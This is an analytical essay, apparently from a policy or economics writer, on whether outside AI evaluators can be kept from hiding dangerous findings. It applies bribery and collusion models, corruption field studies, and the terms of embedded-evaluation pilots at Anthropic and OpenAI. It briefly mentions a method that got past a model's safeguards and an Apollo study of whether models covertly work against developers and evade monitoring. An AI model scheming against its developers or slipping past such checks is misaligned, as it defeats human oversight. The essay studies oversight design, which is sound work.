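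Anthropic maintains that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. It trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. If Fable was worth $9 million to $18 million a day, the earlier estimate for a typical new model, 18 days offline cost about $160 million to $320 million. Officials could instead have required Anthropic to pass more hacking questions to the weaker model while it built the filter. That would have been cheaper for Anthropic and might have given much the same protection, though the government may have known about dangers it didn't disclose.

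Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Even a well-designed scale of mild responses can't lower the stake if developers don't know about it, because they will base their offers on what they fear officials might do.

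### Findings that should stop a release

A low-stakes system works worst for the most dangerous findings. Under the two-day limit, the evaluator would report the water-supply flaw and collect its reward, but the model would still go on sale with the flaw in it. Water companies could use the report to take precautions, but the principal would have obtained an honest report by promising to do almost nothing about what it revealed.

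The promise would also be hard to believe. A government that learned a popular model could help someone poison a city's water would face enormous pressure to stop the release, whatever limit it had set. Customers might also leave, and no regulator can limit that loss. If the developer expects either reaction, its stake is far above $20 million and a $10 million reward won't secure the report. The June order makes that expectation reasonable. A promise of a mild response is therefore most believable when the finding is mild.

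For severe findings, the principal may do better to keep the power to stop a release and accept that some reports will never arrive. Suppose a flaw gives a 10% chance of an attack that does $30 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $3 billion. A full repair prevents all of it and costs the developer $1 billion, for a net benefit of $2 billion. A two-day delay leaves time for a crude fix that prevents a fifth of the harm, for a net benefit of $580 million, but the evaluator always reports because the principal can afford the reward.

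The full response is better on average if the chance of an honest report is above 29%. If the expected harm is $30 billion, that threshold falls to about 21%. If the expected harm is $300 million, a 111-day delay costs more than the harm it prevents, so the mild response is better even if every evaluator is honest. A principal should therefore accept a higher risk of silence to keep the full response when the expected harm is greater.

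This makes second evaluators, criminal penalties for false reports and testers' own consciences more useful than they look when the aim is to rule out collusion completely. In the first example, these protections only have to bring the chance of an honest report above about three in ten.

The principal could also reduce the stake by holding back every model until it has certain safeguards, whatever the evaluator found. If this delays each model by 111 days, it costs $1 billion per model. Only one model in ten has a serious flaw in the invented case, so the delays cost $10 billion for each flawed model. The policy would be worthwhile if a flawed model's expected harm were above that amount and the safeguards dealt with flaws that nobody had reported. The developer could buy an evaluator's statement that the model was safe, so the principal would have to choose safeguards that other people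 can check, such as a filter that blocks nearly all of a fixed set of dangerous requests.

If only a short list of findings could stop a release, and everything else led to milder responses, the principal could concentrate its money where the stakes remain high. Its $10 million would pay for the computing in 25 repeat tests, if each used as much as METR's Hugging Face investigation.

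## Integrity, and whether higher pay strengthens it

The condition R ≥ Δ/k assumes that the evaluator takes whichever payment is larger. But some testers would refuse to hide a method of attacking a city's water supply, whatever they were offered. Rewarding them changes nothing, because they would have reported the finding anyway. So a reward's effect depends on how common these testers are and whether the principal can identify them.

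### Conscience in the reward formula

An evaluator that would never conceal a finding needs no reward, and one that responds only to money needs the full $500 million. Others might give in but would hate having done it. If M is the sum that would just compensate such an evaluator for its bad conscience, the condition becomes

R ≥ Δ/k − M.

M, the moral cost of colluding, deters an evaluator as the loss from exposure does, but the evaluator bears it even if nobody learns of the deal. A moral cost of $20 million therefore counts in full, while a $20 million loss from exposure counts only in proportion to the chance of being caught.

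Auriol (2004), in *The Cost of Corruption in Procurement and Public Purchase*, models integrity as a discount on illegal money instead. An official with a discount of δ values each illicit dollar at 1/(1 + δ), so the reward in the present notation is Δ/[k(1 + δ)]. At a transfer cost of 2, the two versions give quite different results:

| Evaluator | Reward needed for a $1 billion stake | Reward needed for a $10 billion stake |
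|---|---|---|
| Responds only to money | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Has a fixed moral cost of $100 million | $400 million | $4.9 billion |
| Values an illicit dollar at 50 cents (δ = 1) | $250 million | $2.5 billion |
| Values an illicit dollar at 10 cents (δ = 9) | $50 million | $500 million |
| Would never conceal | Nothing | Nothing |

If conscience adds a fixed sum to the bribe an evaluator would require, a valuable enough release will make that sum insignificant. If conscience instead makes the evaluator discount the value of any bribe, it remains just as useful at any stake. Neither version accounts for what the evaluator is hiding, which probably matters more than either. A tester who would keep quiet about a model that sometimes insults customers might refuse any sum to hide a way of killing thousands of people, so conscience may work best at preventing evaluators from hiding the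 worst findings.

An evaluator is also more than one person, and a deal to hide a finding works only if everyone who knows about it stays quiet. If half of all testers would take the money and five testers have seen the saved conversations, the chance that all five would take it is about 3%, assuming they decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. A manager could instead decide that the finding isn't serious enough to publish, and the testers might accept this without feeling that they had hidden anything.

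### Paying everyone to deter a few

In Auriol's model, an official buys something for the government and may know that many firms would bid for the contract. The official can prove this, which leads to an auction and a low price, or hide it and give the contract to one firm for a bribe. If the government knew each official's integrity, it could pay each one just enough to refuse bribes. Because it doesn't, it can be sure that even the most corrupt official will refuse only by offering everyone the largest bonus. Auriol finds that the government does better to offer a smaller bonus and accept that some officials will take bribes. The more honest officials are in general, the smaller the bonus should be, because more of it goes to people who would have refused bribes for less.

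*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) reaches a similar result for an auditor who checks a manager and may be honest or dishonest. To prevent collusion, the principal has to reward both kinds of auditor for refusing a bribe. If the principal allows collusion, dishonest auditors weaken the threat of punishment that deters the manager. Allowing collusion can still be cheaper, and always is when the punishment is high enough, presumably because the honest auditors alone are then enough to deter the manager. This reasoning applies to a developer tempted to skip safety work, but not to a flaw that arises by accident.

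These results are an exception to the equivalence principle, which allowed the principal to consider only contracts that leave no profitable side deal. Strausz (1996), in *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship*, credits Tirole with showing in 1992 that the principle can fail when some supervisors are more scrupulous than others. It also fails in health insurance, where some medical providers would collude with their patients against the insurer. According to Alger and Ma (2003), a contract that deters collusion has to treat every provider as a colluder, so deterrence is worthwhile only if colluders are common. In an earlier version, *Moral Hazard, Insurance and Some Collusion*, Ma and Alger (1999) add that when colluders are rare, the best contract lets them collude and still comes close to the ideal result.

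Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of AI evaluators would conceal a serious finding for money and the other 90% would report it for nothing. A principal that promises $500 million for each serious finding pays $5 billion for every ten reports, only one of which it wouldn't have received anyway. The reward is therefore worth paying only if a concealed finding would do more than $5 billion of harm.

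The threshold is lower for a government that counts only the economic damage done by the taxes. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage, the damage is $150 million for each $500 million reward.

| Evaluators who would conceal | Harm that justifies the reward, counting all the money | Harm that justifies it, counting only tax damage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $300 million |
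| 10% | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1% | $50 billion | $15 billion |

Harm here means the harm a report would prevent, minus the cost of delaying the release. If a flaw has an expected harm of $3 billion and the delay to repair it costs $1 billion, the harm by this definition is $2 billion. If 10% of evaluators are corruptible, a government that counts only the economic damage from taxation as a cost should pay the reward, but a charity spending its own limited money shouldn't.

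The principal can also choose a reward in between, as the government does in Auriol's model. Suppose 60% of evaluators would never conceal a finding, 30% value an illicit dollar at 10 cents, and 10% respond only to money. A $50 million reward is enough for the middle group. Evaluators then report 90% of findings, up from 60%, and the principal pays an average of $45 million per finding. This is worthwhile if a concealed finding does more than $150 million of harm. Winning over the last 10% takes a $500 million reward, ten times as much, which raises the average cost by $455 million per finding and is worthwhile only if the harm is above $4.55 billion.

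The risk of extortion, which Polinsky and Shavell also linked to high rewards, is another reason to stop short of the full reward. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, find that the principal may do best to allow some bribery but never extortion. Auriol would tolerate extortion because, in the procurement model, it only moves part of the firm's profit to the official. Khalil and colleagues object that it discourages good behaviour. Their view seems to fit AI better, because a developer that expected evaluators to demand money after every test would have less reason to do careful safety work or to let them in.

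An honest majority also makes it risky to offer a bribe. Suppose nine evaluators in ten would refuse an offer and report it, while the tenth would accept a token favour. An offer then gives the developer a 10% chance of saving $1 billion and a 90% chance of a fine. A fine above about $111 million makes the offer unprofitable, and the principal pays no reward. This works only for offers that somebody can prove. A developer that works with evaluators for several years could also use small favours to find out which ones are pliable, and approach only those.

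### When the harm could be catastrophic

The expected harm from some of the dangers that frontier evaluations look for could exceed the $5 billion threshold, even though it sounds prohibitive. A flaw with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion has an expected harm of $10 billion. The reward depends only on what the developer would lose, so it doesn't rise with that harm.

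In public purchasing, the bribe and the damage are more closely linked because both come from the contract price. Auriol estimates that the public loses between $1.90 and $5.72 for every dollar of bribes. A developer that spent its entire $1 billion stake on silence about the trillion-dollar flaw would cause $10 of expected harm per dollar, and a worse flaw could make the ratio much higher. Auriol's model also implies that officials who oversee larger contracts should receive disproportionately higher bonuses, so that fewer of them accept bribes. The same reasoning supports paying more to prevent silence about the most dangerous findings.

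Two uncertain numbers weaken this argument. If people are less willing to hide a catastrophe than an ordinary flaw, the share of evaluators who would hide one may be well below 10%. If it is one in 200, the expected harm would have to reach $100 billion to justify the reward. The expected harm is also a guess. If the chance of the disaster is 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected harm falls from $10 billion to $100 million, and the reward isn't worth paying even if every evaluator is corrupt. A principal could defend almost any reward, or none, by choosing these two numbers. The case for the full $500 million is therefore convincing only for a few kinds of finding where nearly everyone would agree that the possible harm is enormous.

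### Better pay for hospital buyers and police officers

A principal could try to make evaluators more honest by raising their ordinary salaries, so they have a good job to lose. Field studies have tested this idea on officials who take bribes or overpay suppliers, with mixed results.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, examined whether better-paid purchasing managers bought more cheaply during the crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals. They compared the prices hospitals paid for identical basic supplies, since a high price for these suggests corruption or carelessness. In the first months, when managers could expect the closest scrutiny, prices fell regardless of pay. Later, when auditing was at an intermediate level, a 10% higher wage was associated with prices more than 2% lower.

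This pattern fits Becker and Stigler's theory, in which higher pay deters misconduct only when the chance of being caught is neither very high nor very low. Even badly paid managers behave if they are almost sure to be caught, and well-paid managers have no reason to fear for their jobs if nobody is checking. Wages weren't assigned at random, though, so something else about the better-paying hospitals may have contributed to the pattern.

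U4's *Pay for honesty* (2008), a briefing from an anti-corruption research centre, describes an earlier analysis of 33 hospitals in the city. Purchasing managers earned an average of $1,295 a month, about $375 more than they could have earned elsewhere. The analysis found no relationship between the size of this premium and the prices the hospital paid, probably because managers weren't at risk of losing the premium. The city was collecting data that showed large price differences, but it didn't dismiss, discipline or even investigate any purchasing managers in that period.

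In Venezuela, hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies. Staff estimated a 31% chance of being caught for graft and a 72% chance for missing work without an excuse, and 40% of hospitals said they had never investigated possible graft. The researchers suspected that some directors and purchasing managers were working together and took high salaries as well as bribes. If so, the high pay was a product of corruption and couldn't have prevented it.

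A larger pay rise in Ghana gives the clearest warning. In July 2010 the government doubled police salaries, partly to stop officers from taking money from truck drivers, and left other officials' pay unchanged. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used records from more than 2,100 truck trips between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Drivers wrote down every payment and delay, and paid an average of 27 bribes per trip. All the trucks had their papers in order, so officers had no good reason to charge them. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the change in police behaviour with changes among Ghanaian customs officers and officials across the border.

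Relative to customs officers, the police spent 19% longer arguing for each bribe after the raise, and the bribes grew by 25% to 28%. The police let 19% of trucks pass without paying, up from 10% before the raise, but they stopped trucks more often, so the number of bribes per trip didn't change. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise may have changed the officers' idea of what someone in their position ought to earn. They also mention that relatives may have asked better-paid officers for more money, though they doubt this explains the whole effect.

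Police bribes may already have been rising faster than customs bribes over the longer period, so part of the increase could be an older trend. The finding that police tried harder to collect bribes is more secure, and there is little sign that the raise reduced bribery. Enforcement didn't improve along with pay, so the officers had a better job but hardly more risk of losing it. A World Bank paper, *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, cites other studies, some of which associate higher public wages with less corruption and some of which find no significant effect.

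All this evidence concerns salaries, which officials receive whether or not they are honest. We can infer little from it about the effect of paying someone for reporting one damaging finding. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat is a closer comparison. The sums were also far smaller than those at stake in a model release. The average bribe in Ghana was just under $1. The premium in Buenos Aires was $4,500 a year, and a tester's equal share of the developer's $500 million would equal about 3,700 years of that premium.

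A police officer who asks for a one-dollar bribe many times a day, alongside colleagues who do the same, probably stops thinking of it as a moral decision. An AI tester might get one serious offer in a career and would know exactly what it meant. That could make the tester more likely to refuse, but it also means that nobody, including the tester, has much experience to predict whether they would. The lesson from policing that best applies to AI testing is that good pay does little to prevent bribery unless people who take bribes run a real risk of losing that pay.

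### Could a reward weaken the moral motive?

Paying people for something they already consider a duty can make them less willing to do it. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the question included a yearly payment to each resident.

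Experiments on actual behaviour have found effects similar to the survey's. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents saw the extra time as a service they could buy, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), they sent students out to collect charitable donations. Students promised 1% of the proceeds collected about a third less than unpaid students, while those promised 10% collected more than the 1% group but slightly less than the unpaid students.

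Rewards for AI evaluators are dangerous mainly when they are too small. Suppose that 10% of evaluators would conceal a serious finding without a reward, and that a $50 million reward leads another 10% to think of findings as something to sell. The developer can easily outbid $50 million, so the share of honest reports falls from 90% to 80%, and the principal pays $50 million for each one it still gets. A $500 million reward wouldn't have this problem, because even an evaluator that cared only about money would report. Unfortunately, a charity or a small agency can afford only the rewards that might backfire.

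Professional testers may react differently from parents and student volunteers. None of these experiments involved a choice between a reward and a bribe, and hiding a public danger is far more serious than being late. In Gujarat, auditors reported more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, but many had been filing false readings before the experiment, so they may have had little professional pride for the money to displace. A principal could reduce the risk by paying evaluators well for careful work in general and keeping large rewards for the few findings where it can pay the full amount.

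### Who chooses the work, and what else they want

Pay also affects who applies for the job. *Taxes and Bribery* (Besley and McLaren, 1993) compares three wages for tax inspectors, some of whom are honest. A government can match what inspectors would earn elsewhere, pay enough extra to deter bribery, or pay less than they would earn elsewhere. The paper calls the lowest of these a capitulation wage, because only people who expect to take bribes will accept it. Any of the three can bring in the most revenue after costs, depending on the circumstances. In Wane's model, paying tax inspectors purely by commission is best only if all of them are corruptible. If some are honest, the best arrangement lies between a commission and a fixed wage.

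Many testers at nonprofits could probably earn more at an AI developer, so by Besley and McLaren's reasoning their pay looks like a capitulation wage. But people also accept low pay for work they believe in, and they are likely to be harder to bribe than average. A low salary can also attract someone who sees a year or two of testing as a route to a job at a developer, and who therefore has a reason from the first day to avoid offending future employers. A $500 million reward would change the mix of testers by attracting people who wanted the money.

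Dedication to a mission protects against bribes much better than against other influences. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* describes middle managers in bureaucracies who can't hire, fire or promote anyone, and so gain nothing from being strict. They do gain from good relations with their staff, so they tend to slant what they tell senior management, even though no one pays them to. An evaluator whose employees have friends at the developer, as METR acknowledges in disclosing its own social ties, could start to slant its findings in the same way.

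Access is a stronger temptation for a nonprofit. Early access to a model costs a developer little but could be worth millions to an organisation that exists to test such models, whereas most favours are worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver. The supply of such favours is limited, so they wouldn't add up to $500 million, but an evaluator that would turn down a bribe might still soften a sentence in its report to keep its place in the next round of tests. It could even justify this as a way of staying able to catch something worse.

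Shared beliefs can have the same effect. If the testers think this developer is the most careful in the industry, and that a delay would send its customers to a reckless competitor, silence might seem the responsible choice. M is then negative in the formula, and the evaluator leans towards concealment before the developer offers anything. A reward would have to outweigh that conviction as well as any bribe. Adding a second evaluator with different friends and opinions seems a better remedy than money.

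This would all be easier if the principal could see who was honest, but an evaluator's record gives little information. In the invented case, an honest evaluator reports a serious finding in 5% of its tests, so it has a 66% chance of reporting none in eight tests. A corrupt evaluator that hides every serious finding always reports none. If the principal initially believes there is a 10% chance that an evaluator is corrupt, eight clean reports raise that to only about 14%. A published serious finding is much better evidence of honesty, although an evaluator might report findings that cost the developer $10 million and still take a bribe to hide one that would cost $1 billion.

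Even real restraint may have little to do with integrity. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2012) studied an Indian employment programme in which officials could steal from workers' wages. When the official wage rose, officials could steal more, but they also had more future theft to lose if they were caught. Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that this caution reduced the effect of the wage increase on theft by about 64%. An evaluator that hoped for years of small favours from developers would have a similar reason to behave well while anyone was watching.

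## What current AI testing contracts and laws provide

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive promised something similar. The contracts that followed let evaluators see much more than before. The companies and evaluators have announced no reward for a damaging finding, so honest reporting depends on the other factors in the condition: how much the developer would lose from a report, how likely a secret deal is to be discovered, whom the law would then punish, how many outsiders hold the same evidence, and how averse the evaluator is to lying.

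### Anthropic's evaluators

METR's team was the first to move into Anthropic's offices. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes six people working there on company equipment. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic removed information and whether its findings depended heavily on it.

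METR used these rights in November, when it published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but publicly disagreed with the company by finding it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would have left that out. Still, the review came out almost four months after the date it concerned, so it probably put much less revenue at risk than a finding just before a launch would.

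Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and with Accenture, and it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the rule on dependence. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of testing. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc reports. Companies that do this much ordinary business together have many ways to do each other favours that would look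 like normal commerce, such as a discount or an introduction to a client.

Accenture's own $1 billion could also work like a bond in reverse, penalizing Accenture for offending Anthropic instead of for colluding with it. If Accenture hires people and builds systems mainly to test Anthropic's models, that investment would lose much of its value if Anthropic ended the partnership. This threat would weaken if other developers hired Accenture too. Like Accenture, Arthur Andersen was large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it still wasn't strict with Enron.

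### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their assignments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

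Each of the four evaluators covers a different subject, so for most findings only one of them is likely to hold the evidence. In those cases n is 1 in the formula for a shared prize, Δ/(nk), and the prize is still $500 million, so having four evaluators is a weaker defence against collusion than it may seem.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

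Transluce controls the text of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there.

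Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

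Goodfire's role is less like an inspector's. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Nothing suggests that the reported approach was related to what Goodfire might find. But it weakens the earlier argument that a developer could hide only modest favours. If a developer overpaid by 10% for an evaluator worth $5 billion, the evaluator's owners would gain $500 million, the full reward in the invented case. The payment would be public and appear lawful, and the owners would receive almost all of its value. A developer couldn't reward METR or Transluce this way because they are nonprofits without shareholders.

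The table compares three of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies access, equipment and office space | Anthropic | Transluce takes no fee, while OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and office space |
| Who controls publication? | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | No agreed standard yet | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions and without results on internal-only models |
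| Who sees the full evidence? | METR's team and Anthropic | Accenture's team and Anthropic | Transluce's team, OpenAI and the foundation's committee |

The announcements mention no penalty for an evaluator that hides a finding, beyond any damage to its reputation. They also don't commit the developer to delaying a release if the evaluator finds something serious. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. However, a developer also gains less from hiding findings that are unlikely to affect a release, so it takes less pay to keep the evaluator honest.

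OpenAI's protocols also cover cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. If an evaluator's staff had to wait before taking a job at the company, a promised job would be worth less to them, but the wait would not reduce the value of favours to the evaluator as an organisation.

### Silence without a bribe

Some of these terms give the developer for free the secrecy it would otherwise have to buy. Suppose the tester in the invented case works under a contract like Transluce's and finds the water-supply flaw in a model that only the developer's staff can use. The tester can't publish the finding, so the developer has no reason to pay a bribe to keep it from the public. The foundation's committee would still receive the report and could press for a delay. A bribe would be worthwhile only if the developer expected the committee to do that.

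The right to redact has a similar effect. Suppose the developer can remove the saved conversations from the report but must leave in the evaluator's conclusion that the model is dangerous. Without evidence, that conclusion might cost the developer $100 million in lost customers and cause no delay. The stake then falls from $1 billion to $100 million, and the reward needed to keep the evaluator honest falls from $500 million to $50 million. However, the public learns much less from an honest report when the evidence is missing.

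Many of these restrictions have good reasons. The saved conversations could help someone attack a real water supply, and a developer's training methods are valuable to its competitors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix a problem before publication. This delay protects users if the flaw is in a model already on sale. But a secret deal would be easiest to make during the delay, when the developer and the evaluator know about the flaw and the public doesn't.

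An honest evaluator needs the right to publish in order to report a finding, and the right to tell readers about redactions protects it from a developer that wants to weaken its report. But neither right gives an evaluator a reason to turn down $500 million, and an evaluator that has agreed to stay silent wouldn't use either one.

A developer can also avoid an unwelcome finding by narrowing the test. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports such a complaint on 4 December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports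 that OpenAI calls Apollo's account a mischaracterisation.

Whoever is right, the complaint shows that these contracts can make disagreements public. Apollo criticised a company it depends on for access, and did so during the pilot. The models of collusion don't account for such disputes, because they assume that the supervisor either has the evidence or doesn't, and that the agent can't decide what the supervisor may look for.

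### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic, but praises METR for its candour and professionalism.

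The second objection is about money. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, a benefit Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic.

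Gyges also notes that METR has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison misleading because those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

Friendships can make an evaluator feel less guilty about staying silent and make favours easier to arrange. The free computing seems less worrying, since the $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation came to about 0.6% of what METR's donors pledged in six months. The power to end METR's access is probably the most serious of these problems, because METR could hardly do this kind of work without that access.

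METR discloses the ties, so readers can discount its conclusions if they want to. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. She wasn't replying to Gyges, but her proposal is a partial answer, because it would make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

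Cotra accepts that readers must still trust an evaluator not to lie outright. Outsiders can use published evidence to check whether METR drew the right conclusions from what it reports, but they can't use it to detect a finding that an evaluator left out, which is the kind of lie the theory of collusion is about. A second evaluator with the same access might discover the omission, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced one that would repeat METR's work.

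### Employees who talk to evaluators

A deal is harder to keep secret when employees know about the finding, but OpenAI's pilot limits their contact with the assessors. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

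OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

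The pilot began after a dispute over staff. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. All three later said they feared OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak called the promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

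Employees who see a colleague lose a job after working closely with outside evaluators may become more careful about what they tell evaluators, even if the company had a good reason for the dismissal. With no prize on offer, even a small fear of dismissal could keep them quiet.

### Nobody rewards the finding

In the economic models, the principal sets the supervisor's pay and pays more for a damaging report. Under current contracts, the developer chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see, and sometimes pays it. The public wants the truth but isn't a party to the contract, so no one fills the principal's role and the reward R for a damaging report is zero.

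The condition can still hold without a reward if the stake is small enough. Combining the earlier versions, an evaluator reports honestly with no reward if its moral cost M and its expected loss from exposure together outweigh the developer's best offer:

M + qL ≥ [(1 − q)Δ − qF]/k.

The table uses the earlier figures of $20 million for L, the evaluator's loss from exposure, and 2 for k, the transfer cost. It assumes no fine on the developer and a cost of $9 million for each day of delay.

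| Chance of exposure (q) | Evaluator's moral cost (M) | Largest stake at which it reports honestly | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | $4.4 million | 12 hours |
| 50% | Nothing | $40 million | 4 days |
| 10% | $100 million | $227 million | 25 days |
| 50% | $100 million | $440 million | 49 days |

Under these assumptions, an evaluator without a conscience would report only trivial problems. With the numbers in the table, conscience makes a bigger difference than detection. Nobody knows the true values, but honest reports on major releases currently seem to depend mostly on the evaluators' character.

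The real reward for honest reporting may even be negative. Suppose a damaging report would cost the evaluator $5 million in future access, while staying silent, with a 10% chance of exposure, would cost it an expected $2 million. An evaluator that cared only about money would then stay silent even if the developer offered it nothing.

OpenAI's arrangement with the Safety and Security Committee comes closest to providing a principal. The committee receives Transluce's full findings and can hear Transluce's complaints. But the committee belongs to the foundation connected with OpenAI, and under Transluce's terms it has no role in choosing or paying the evaluators.

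Anthropic also says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised the American government that they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Developers can still choose their evaluators under this pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly satisfies the accord, but not the stronger promise of employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive made in September.

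### What the laws punish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could violate this rule if it knew about the water-supply flaw but told the public it had found nothing serious. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the amount at stake in the invented case.

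New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and it requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' incident rules probably wouldn't apply to a flaw that an evaluator found before release, because they mainly cover harm that has already happened and other serious failures outside testing.

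SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger to the authorities. These are the people most likely to know that an evaluator found something. The protection reduces what they would lose by speaking, but the law doesn't offer them a financial award. It covers the developer's employees, so it probably doesn't protect a tester who works for an outside evaluator.

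Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Developers can't cancel these audits after a bad report, as they could with a voluntary pilot. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can still offer to hire the same one next year, as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment. An annual audit could also easily miss a flaw in a model that the company releases a month later.

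The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was about $33.1 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and 3% of that is $993 million, so a fine based on the full year could exceed the $1 billion stake. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models or for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information.

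| Law | Maximum fine | Compared with a $1 billion stake | Who pays |
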